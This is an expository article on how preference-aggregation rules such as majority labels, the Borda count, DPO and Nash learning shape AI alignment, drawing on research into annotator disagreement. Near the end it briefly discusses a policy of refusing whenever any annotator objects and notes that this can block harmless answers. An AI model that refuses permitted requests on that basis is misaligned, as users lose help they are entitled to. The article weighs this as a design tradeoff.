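*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average satisfaction a training method can lose by learning only from comparisons. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. A method's distortion is the average utility of the best possible model divided by that of the model the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users could end up with half the possible satisfaction.

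In their model, a user chooses response $x$ over $y$ with probability $\sigma(s\,[u(x)-u(y)])$, where $s$ sets how reliably votes follow utilities. (Gölz and colleagues write $\beta$, which has a different meaning in DPO.) If each user gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}.$$

The proof uses a population in which a small minority loves one response and a large majority is almost indifferent. Let $s = 5$, and suppose 2.5 percent of users give response A a utility of 1 and everything else 0, while the others give A 0 and everything else 0.01. The few strong preferences balance the many faint ones, so every pair splits 50–50. A's average utility is 0.025, about 2.5 times the roughly 0.01 of each other response, but the votes don't distinguish A from the rest.

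In this analysis, DPO is equivalent to RLHF and follows the Borda count. When training can move the model any distance from the reference, DPO's distortion is at most $D(s)^2$, and for large $s$ it is at least about $s$, which is twice the unavoidable minimum.

| $s$ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Minimum for any method | Upper bound for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
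| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

If the model has to stay close to the reference, DPO's distortion can grow exponentially with $s$. The example behind this result is a more extreme version of the mix-of-pairs problem. Most comparisons involve a response C that the reference model almost never writes, so training can't raise it to a useful probability. The model has to choose between A and B, whose scores come almost entirely from comparisons with C. A tiny minority who prefer B to C can then put B ahead of A, although A has a far higher average utility. This matters for any developer whose pairs come from other models, since the trained model may not write many of those responses.

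Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the minimum $D(s)$ in all these settings. It looks for a model whose responses no other permitted model would beat in a vote. In the running example, that model responds with A, because A beats both alternatives. But with the scores of 6, 3 and 0, B has a higher average than A, so a method with the best worst-case guarantee can still do worse than DPO on a particular population.

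A system with information about its users doesn't have to choose one winning response for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that can answer differently for different, possibly overlapping groups. Each group gets the guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the whole population. In a test with human ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, the worst-served group's distortion was 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. In the running example, such a model could give brief answers to the 60 percent and medium ones to the rest. It would need information about each user's group both during training and in use.

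### Unanimous preferences, copies and cycles

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a theorem by Ge and colleagues about two properties that any fair voting rule should have. Pareto optimality requires the result to rank one option above another if every voter does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the result to follow the majority on every pair whenever a single ranking can do so. If a response's score must be a weighted sum of a few fixed features, a broad class of training losses, including the logistic loss that DPO uses, fails both requirements.

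The Borda count fails the second property, as the example shows, but satisfies the first, because if everyone prefers B to C, B wins at least as often as C against any third option. The Pareto failure therefore comes from the restriction on scores. A model that can't adjust one response's score without moving others may have to violate even a unanimous preference. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) restore both properties by reweighting the loss.

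Near-copies of a response can also change the winner. Suppose a dataset contains ten responses to one question, only one of which is long. A comes first under the one-fifth rule. Adding three near-copies of the long response raises the share of long responses to 4 in 13, which puts B first. Language models often produce near-copies of the same answer, so this could easily happen by accident.

Majority labels can form a cycle that no ranking satisfies. If a third of annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A. DPO's best fit to these labels is a margin of 0 on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports that, under general preferences, such cycles become almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. The 60–40 population has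 no cycle, however many people vote, so the result depends on opinions being more widely spread.

### The incentive to misreport

Siththaranjan and colleagues, citing earlier work on voting, point out that people can sometimes get a better result under the Borda count by voting against their real preferences. In the example, the 60 percent group wants A but gets B. If its members vote for C whenever they see a B–C pair, B's win share falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and A wins with 0.6. If only a third of the group (20 percent of all annotators) votes this way, A and B tie.

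If the other group responds by also voting for C over B, C wins every B–C pair and its win share rises to 0.7. C then comes first, though it is nobody's first choice and the last choice of 60 percent. With majority labels and honest voting, by contrast, the smaller group can't stop A from winning, because it is outnumbered on both of A's pairs.

Paid annotators have little reason to try this because they see few pairs, don't know how others vote, and may never use the model. The risk is greater when a company trains on feedback from its own users, some of whom may share a goal and coordinate.

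### When the dataset never compares all the options

The usual objection to these results is that real datasets rarely compare every option. HelpSteer3-Preference has two responses for each prompt, so no third response can change the winner. If 60 percent of annotators prefer A to B, A ranks first under both majority labels and individual votes.

The problem can return when the model generalizes across prompts. One prompt may have a brief and a medium answer, another a medium and a long one, and a third a brief and a long one. A model that learns a general preference about length has to fit all three comparisons with one ordering of lengths. The A, B, C example then applies, with kinds of response as the options.

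The theorems no longer hold exactly in that case, because they assume a separate score for every response to one prompt. Gölz and colleagues leave out generalization between prompts. A language model can favour brief answers to factual questions and long ones to requests for advice, which removes some of the conflict. It can also treat unrelated responses alike, which adds conflicts that the annotators never had. The proofs therefore show that the winner can change, but give no estimate of how often it does.

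The experiments only partly fill this gap. When Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on synthetic data, the learned scores closely followed the Borda count. They also trained reward models on HH-RLHF labels for helpfulness, harmlessness or both, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 52 percent of the time, the harmlessness model 4 percent and the combined model 25 percent. The combined model's score therefore blended conflicting standards, but those standards came from two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people, and GPT-3.5 had relabeled half of the data.

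A developer who has the individual votes can check for the problem before training. They can sort the responses into a few kinds, such as brief, medium and long, or refusal, partial answer and full answer, and count the votes between every two kinds. They can then rank the kinds twice, once by majority and once by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes. If the two rankings match, switching between majority labels and individual votes is unlikely to change which kind the model favours. If they differ, refitting the scores with fewer pairs of one kind will show how much the result depends on the mix of pairs.

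## What a single consensus loses

Even when every aggregation rule picks the same winner, the consensus label leaves out how divided the annotators were, whether the losing response was also acceptable, who voted against the winner, and why people voted as they did. Researchers have studied each of these omissions, but mostly outside DPO, in work on reward models, text classifiers and the votes themselves.

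### How divided the annotators were

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models learn which pairs divide people. For each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, they trained one 8-billion-parameter Llama model on majority labels and another on every vote as a separate example. They then grouped held-out pairs by how the annotators had voted. The table gives the average probability that each Bradley-Terry model assigned to the response it scored higher, from 0.5 (indifferent) to 1 (certain).

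| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all votes | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opposed the majority's choice | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most annotators saw a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Diverging, strong preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

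With majority labels, the MultiPref model was slightly more confident on diverging pairs than on agreed ones. Its confidence on diverging pairs averaged 0.798, although no response in those pairs could have received more than 0.75 of the vote, since at least one of the four annotators preferred the other response. Training on every vote lowered this average to 0.663, which is more reasonable for a divided pair. But confidence on agreed pairs fell just as far, so the model became less confident overall without learning which pairs people disagree on. The HelpSteer2 models did separate the two groups, but only by 0.03 to 0.04.

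The most divisive pairs probably get high confidence because their responses differ in obvious ways, as when one refuses and the other complies. A model that gives each response a single score can easily turn such a difference into a large gap in scores. DPO rests on the same Bradley-Terry assumption, so it may well have this problem too, although Zhang and colleagues did not test it.

Researchers have trained reward models that predict an average score and a spread for each response, so the difference between two responses' scores follows a bell curve. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and a larger one as a significant preference. Training adjusts the curves to match the annotators' votes.

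Suppose response A leads response B by 1 point on average in two different pairs. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that 84 percent of people prefer A and almost nobody prefers B. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts 57 percent for A and 31 percent for B. An ordinary reward model would give both pairs the same score gap.

Zhang and colleagues compared how well the models could pick out the diverging pairs. For ordinary reward models, they took a small gap between the two responses' scores as a sign of disagreement. They measured this with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more disputed than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and 1 is perfect. Accuracy is how often the model gave the higher score to the response that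 an annotator preferred.

| Reward model | MultiPref, AUROC | MultiPref, accuracy | HelpSteer2, AUROC | HelpSteer2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 0.663 | 0.482 | 0.683 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 0.438 | 0.648 | 0.489 | 0.678 |
| Average and spread | 0.615 | 0.664 | 0.582 | 0.684 |
| Probabilities of ratings 1 to 5 | not tested | not tested | 0.648 | 0.659 |

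The best distributional model gained about 0.16 in AUROC on each dataset. Accuracy did not fall on MultiPref, but on HelpSteer2 the model that predicted rating probabilities lost about 2 points of accuracy. An earlier version of the average-and-spread model, which ignored ties and the strength of preferences, did worse on both measures (0.549 and 0.533 on MultiPref). Recording ties and preference strength on the annotation form can therefore help a model recognize disagreement.

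An AUROC of 0.615 is still weak, because the model gets the order of a diverging and an agreed pair wrong nearly four times in ten. A developer who has several votes per pair can use the vote split instead. For pairs with only one vote, the model could help choose which ones to send to more annotators. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is cheaper than collecting several votes on every pair.

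### Testing on unanimous and disputed pairs

A single accuracy figure can hide a model's behaviour on disputed pairs, so a developer should test the two kinds separately:

1. Before training, set aside pairs with individual votes, including plenty of both kinds. Keep pairs that share a prompt together, so that no test prompt appears in training.
2. Calculate the margin $z$ of each test pair from the trained and reference models, and convert it to the implied preference $\sigma(z)$.
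3. On unanimous pairs, count how often the model favours the annotators' choice. On disputed pairs, compare the implied preference with the vote share.
4. Have the model write new answers to the disputed prompts, and count how often they take each side.

The soft-label loss works as a test score for step 3. On a pair that judges split 3–2, a model with an implied preference of 0.85 for the majority's response has a loss of 0.856, worse than the 0.693 of a model that learned nothing.

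The original votes exaggerate the majority's lead. If a population is evenly divided, five annotators will still produce a majority of at least 3 to 2 on every pair. The developer can avoid this bias by collecting a second set of votes on the test pairs and comparing the model with those votes. The groups of pairs also need to be large, because an accuracy of about 60 percent measured on 200 disputed pairs is uncertain by roughly 7 points in either direction.

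Step 4 matters because the margin on given responses doesn't show what the model will write. AI judges are a poor choice for scoring the model's own answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave an AI judge pairs from MultiPref, it picked a winner in 73.8 percent of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73.1 percent of those they agreed on. Where annotators disagreed about whether to comply or refuse, the judge preferred the complying response 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent.

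The judges also penalized models that asked what the user meant. On underspecified prompts, requests for clarification scored 6.94 out of 10 on average, while answers that covered several readings scored 8.48. Training a model to handle disagreement carefully may therefore lower its benchmark scores. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. Reporting results on those prompts separately would keep them from affecting the general scores and still show how the model handles disagreement.

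### When more than one response is acceptable

A DPO record marks one response as rejected even if the annotators would have been happy with either. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of when Malaysia became independent. One answer is 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. If a dataset needs one winner, a historically meaningful answer can be marked as rejected.

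To see how often a prompt has several acceptable responses, the team wrote prompts about recurring topics in Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work. Three language models answered each prompt. Twenty Malaysians then marked the responses as acceptable or not, with a short reason for each, and could accept as many as they liked. Three of them judged the responses to each of the 107 prompts in the final dataset.

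On 85 prompts (79 percent), at least two responses had majority support from the three judges. Only 21 prompts had a single such response, and one had none. When the team required all three judges to accept a response, 23 prompts (21.5 percent) still had more than one accepted response.

These figures depend heavily on how readily participants accepted responses. They accepted 65 percent overall. If they had accepted each response at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support, and about 18 percent would have had two or more with unanimous support, which is close to the observed figures. The study therefore shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but the 79 percent isn't evidence that different cultural perspectives made them acceptable. The written reasons offer some support for that claim. For example, on a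 prompt about solidarity with Gaza at work, two participants accepted a less popular response because it balanced moral principle with career obligations. However, the team chose these examples as illustrations.

Chua and colleagues report that picking one winner per prompt changes which response seems most popular. The response shown as A won 57 prompts and the one shown as B won 36, although B had more acceptances overall (220 to 212). But responses tied for the lead on 44 prompts, so A's advantage may come partly from how the team broke ties.

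The researchers don't present the 79 percent as a national estimate. Some age groups had only one participant, and each prompt had only three judges, assigned at random. They suggest that the figure is a lower bound, because some regional questions may have gone to people from elsewhere. But they chose subjects on which a person's background might affect the answer, so ordinary requests could give a different result. They did not train a model on the judgments.

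For an individual user, the loss may be small, since a person who would accept either of two responses isn't harmed by getting one of them. But a model trained on many such pairs learns to avoid a kind of answer that most people would accept and some users may need.

Developers can reduce this loss by asking annotators whether each response is acceptable as well as which one is better. They can then build DPO pairs from one acceptable and one unacceptable response, and give pairs of equally acceptable responses a soft label of 0.5. If most annotators accept both responses but clearly prefer one, the preference is still worth recording along with its vote share.

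### Whose judgments drop out

Majority voting discards some people's judgments more often than others', because a view held by a minority of annotators wins a share of the pairs even smaller than its share of annotators. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) explains that majority voting moves the average rating away from the population's because it doesn't discard ratings at random. A representative pool of annotators doesn't prevent this, because the judgments are discarded after everyone has voted.

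*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measures how well majority labels represent individual annotators by comparing the two in three datasets covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority label. About a third of the 1,481 sentiment annotators also had very low agreement, even though each person's own vote counted towards the majority. Some of these annotators may have been careless, and kappa tends to be low for rare labels, which may affect the disgust result.

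The researchers then compared groups of sentiment annotators. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority labels and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The gap between the racial groups is small compared with the variation within each (standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.27). The reported test also has 2,390 observations, more than the number of annotators, which the paper does not explain. The evidence that majority labels poorly represent many individuals is therefore stronger than the evidence that they poorly represent particular groups, though Ali and colleagues did find group differences in toxicity ratings.

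Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied what happens when a model learns from majority labels. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on about half of the posts. The team trained three versions of BERT, an early and fairly small language model. The first learned from the majority labels, and the second from the share of votes each label received. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators and averaged their predictions.

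| Result on test posts | Majority labels | Vote shares | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on all posts | 69.1% | 69.1% | 68.8% |
| Confidence when wrong on posts split between hateful and offensive | 71.0% | 64.8% | 49.5% |

The overall accuracy of 69 percent hides a gap of 22 to 28 points. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training method can't recover what majority voting discards, and that developers need to change how they collect the judgments.

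The accuracy figures don't fully support that conclusion, because the test counts the majority's answer as correct on disputed posts, and a model that had learned the vote shares perfectly would still choose that answer. A 2–1 vote also depends partly on chance, which limits how accurately any model can predict it. The confidence figures are fairer evidence. Training on vote shares reduced misplaced confidence by 6 points without lowering overall accuracy, while the version with one output per annotator reduced it by 21 points but was less accurate on disputed posts.

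HateXplain also gives some insight into why people disagreed, because annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. On posts split between hateful and offensive, the team measured the overlap between two annotators' highlights by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had. The average overlap was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one. Most of these annotators had apparently noticed the same words but drew the line for hate speech in different places. However, a slur is easy to find, so someone choosing labels carelessly might highlight it too. With three annotators per post and no information about their backgrounds, the researchers can't tell whether the disagreements reflect culture, personal judgment or error.

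### The reasons behind a vote

Suppose that three annotators judge whether a response is correct and whether it is complete, and approve it only if it is both.

| Annotator | Correct? | Complete? | Approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The majority votes conflict even though each annotator's judgments are consistent. Most annotators find the response correct and most find it complete, yet most reject it. If they are comparing it with a safe but vague alternative, and choose the response only when they approve of it, the DPO record lists it as rejected. The record doesn't show that each requirement had majority support.

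*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes this paradox in a court with three judges. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. The judges' votes follow the pattern in the table, so the verdict depends on whether the court counts votes on the two questions or on liability itself.

Whether annotators vote on each question separately or only on the overall verdict affects which mistakes a preference dataset's labels contain. Suppose three annotators judge whether a response is correct and whether it is complete, and each answer has an independent 70 percent chance of being right. If the response is both correct and complete, separate votes approve it 61 percent of the time and an overall vote approves it 49 percent of the time. The paradox occurs in the difference, about 13 percent of cases, where majorities find the response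 correct and complete but a majority rejects it overall. If the response is correct but incomplete, separate votes wrongly approve it 17 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the overall vote. Separate votes therefore approve more good responses but also more flawed ones.

List and Pettit prove that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No rule can guarantee consistent group answers if it accepts every consistent combination of individual answers, gives everyone equal influence, and decides each question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. A developer therefore has to let the answers to some questions determine the answers to others, or accept that the group's answers may contradict each other.

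*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority voting avoids this paradox if the annotators can be ordered in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other. This holds when annotators differ only in strictness. Suppose a strict annotator judges a response neither correct nor complete, a moderate one judges it correct but incomplete, and a lenient one judges it both correct and complete. The majority then finds the response correct but incomplete and rejects it, which is consistent. The annotators in the table cannot be ordered this way.

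People can also cast the same vote for different reasons. Suppose a user asks about a medicine. Response A gives the maximum dose with a strong warning, and response B gives only general advice. One annotator chooses A because the warning makes it safer, and another because it states the dose. The vote is 2–0, but they would probably disagree if A left out the warning. The consensus label records neither reason, so the model has to infer from other pairs whether to give more doses or more warnings.

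Annotators can disagree on the winner even when they agree on every fact. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* gives the example of someone asking how to get to campus. One answer names two options and mentions the cost, while the other is shorter and recommends a single option. The first answer wins 0.70 to 0.30 if options and cost count for 70 percent of the decision, and the second wins by the same margin if brevity and a clear recommendation count for 70 percent. A label naming only the winner doesn't record which weights the annotator used.

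In MultiPref, annotators rated each criterion separately and also made an overall choice. Their overall choices fitted their own ratings far better than the other annotators' average ratings. This suggests that combining people's ratings on each criterion and then choosing a winner can give a different result from combining their overall choices. But the analysis compared individuals with their peers, so it doesn't show how often the two methods would pick different winners for a group.

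Annotators' recorded reasons may be inaccurate. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) cite psychological research in which people often could not report accurately how they had reached a decision. They instead infer each annotator's rules from the labels. They detect which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, appear in a text, then fit a simple model for each annotator that treats text as safe unless some combination of those concepts makes it unsafe.

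The models predicted AI annotators' labels with more than 80 percent accuracy, and the team also applied the models to human safety ratings. The method requires no extra work from annotators, but it needs enough labels from each person to learn their rules, which many preference datasets lack. It also classifies single texts as safe or unsafe, so a developer would have to adapt it to comparisons.

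### The case for consensus

Some dissent is error, and preserving it trains the model on mistakes. Oesterling and colleagues give the example of annotators who are asked to label only the model's response but also judge the user's request. If two of five annotators misread the task this way, a soft label of 0.6 preserves their mistake as if it were a legitimate minority view, while a majority label removes it. Correcting the instructions and asking again is better still, but that isn't always possible with an existing dataset.

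A deployed model also has to choose one response. It can't both refuse and comply with a request, and users who ask for a short answer don't want a survey of opinions. Xu and colleagues argue that datasets should preserve human variation for its own sake, but they accept that a single decision is sometimes unavoidable. They compare this to a court that issues one binding ruling by majority vote and records the dissenting opinions. A preference dataset can do the same by storing the vote split and the judges' reasons next to the consensus label, so that another developer can apply a different rule later.

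The need for one decision is strongest in safety. If a model complies with a dangerous request in 20 percent of its answers because annotators were divided, someone who asks ten times has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Safety rules also need to be predictable, and a model that refuses one wording of a request but accepts another is hard to rely on or correct.

A model can apply one consistent rule to everyone without following the majority. For example, *Diverging Preferences* mentions a policy of refusing whenever any annotator thinks the model should. This would reduce the harm from dangerous answers, but one overcautious annotator could block a harmless answer, so a developer might reserve the policy for requests where the possible harm is severe.

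Preserving disagreement can also preserve prejudice. Suppose 40 percent of annotators see nothing wrong with a joke that demeans a religious minority and prefer it to a harmless one. With a soft label of 0.6 for the harmless joke, training would push the model back towards the demeaning one whenever the model's implied preference for the harmless joke exceeded 0.6. A majority label would keep pushing the model away from the demeaning joke. But if 60 percent of annotators preferred the demeaning joke, the majority label would train the model to write it, and the soft label would limit the damage. Neither rule distinguishes prejudice from a reasonable difference of opinion, so the developer has to decide whose judgment should count on that subject.

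For hate speech, Muhumuza and colleagues recommend including annotators from the communities that the posts target. Because repeatedly reading slurs about one's own community is harmful, they also call for fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, add that predicting a group's opinion risks treating its members as if they all thought alike. They advise using such predictions to find examples that need more judgments from a community, and leaving the judgments to its members.
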